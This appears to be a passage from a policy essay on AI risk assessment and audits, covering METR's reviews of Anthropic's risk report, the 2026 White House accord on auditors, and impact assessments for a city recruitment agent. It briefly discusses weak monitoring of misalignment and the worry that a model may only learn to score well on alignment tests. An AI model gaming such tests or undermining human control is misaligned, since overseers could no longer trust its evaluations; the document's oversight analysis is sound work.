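In the testing group METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm in July was probably low. This does not conflict with the break-ins, which were serious but not catastrophic. But they based their conclusion mainly on the models not yet being capable enough, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

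Someone who reads only the rating cannot tell whether a model is safe because it has good safeguards or because it is not very capable. Good safeguards might still work at the next release, but a model that is safe only because of its limited capability may stop being safe.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and they did not change any conclusions during the company's check. METR later got much more access for a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information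 could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR on much of the reasoning, though METR could say which important evidence was missing.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was "very low". By August the company had raised its rating to "low", though it is unclear how much the review contributed to the change. METR accepted the new rating in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

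*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and it acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to people at those companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. METR's published disagreements are some evidence against the concern about social ties. They do not resolve the concern about revocable authority, because a company can still deny a reviewer access to its next report after being criticised.

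### Auditors by 31 December

The US government has asked AI companies to hire their own outside reviewers. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, but reports from December name SpaceX instead of xAI.

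The accord had no dates, but the companies agreed some in December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each will do the following by 31 December 2026:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

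Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before the standards they would presumably audit against. Each company also writes its own standards, so an auditor could confirm that a company had met a very low one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord's audit arrangements a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter rules, but the question is reasonable. Financial auditors need a licence and can lose it, but no comparable system covers people who audit the safety of AI models.

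Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because auditors need claims they can check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. A company may report good scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the model to do well on them. Cotra sees a valuable role for outside reviewers but thinks companies should first publish more of their evidence.

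This objection applies much less to the city's recruitment agent. An auditor can count how many men and women reach the shortlist, test whether the agent's account can open a sickness record, and add a false requirement to see who notices. These checks have right answers, so outside audit is likely to work better for everyday harms than for the catastrophic risks the accord was partly meant to address. However, the accord's auditors will examine six large companies and will not look at the permissions a city gives its agent.

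### Is a weak assessment better than none?

Critics argue that an organisation has little reason to find fault with a system it wants to use. Uuk reports that several civil society groups made a similar point about AI developers in an open letter to European leaders. The groups object that the most demanding duties in the EU rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power. Anthropic's July explanation supports their objection, since it was wrong in a way that suited the company. But the company corrected it in public, and outsiders could see the correction because the first version had been published in writing.

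A written assessment also gives regulators a record they can question companies about. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through measures ranging from information requests to fines. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, where the EU was affected, and how they have changed their risk assessments. The Commission will be able to judge their answers more easily against assessments written before the incidents than against explanations written afterwards.

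The complaint about box-ticking is harder to answer, because a false "no" about internet access looks the same on paper as a true one. The evidence for each important entry should therefore come from a test. For "the agent cannot open personnel files", this could be a dated record of a failed attempt to open one through the agent's account. Testing takes more work than ticking a box, but there may be only ten or twenty such entries, and the city can repeat the tests automatically after each update.

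An assessment can also come too late to change much, but the organisation chooses when to start. The Catalan university team that redesigned its dropout platform was still deciding what each user would see, so it could make changes easily. Amsterdam ran its pilot late in the project, when the system was harder to change, but before the model could affect every applicant.

Many assessments also carry no power to block a system's use. An employer in New York can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool, and a company can weaken its own rules. Calvin charges that Anthropic's latest safety policy dropped its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. European data protection law is stricter, because the regulator can prohibit the processing if a high risk remains after a DPIA.

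The FRIA has no such step, and the city does not have to wait for the authority's approval. Unless the DPIA also shows a high remaining risk, only the city's own senior manager is certain to be able to stop the recruitment agent before it reads its first application.
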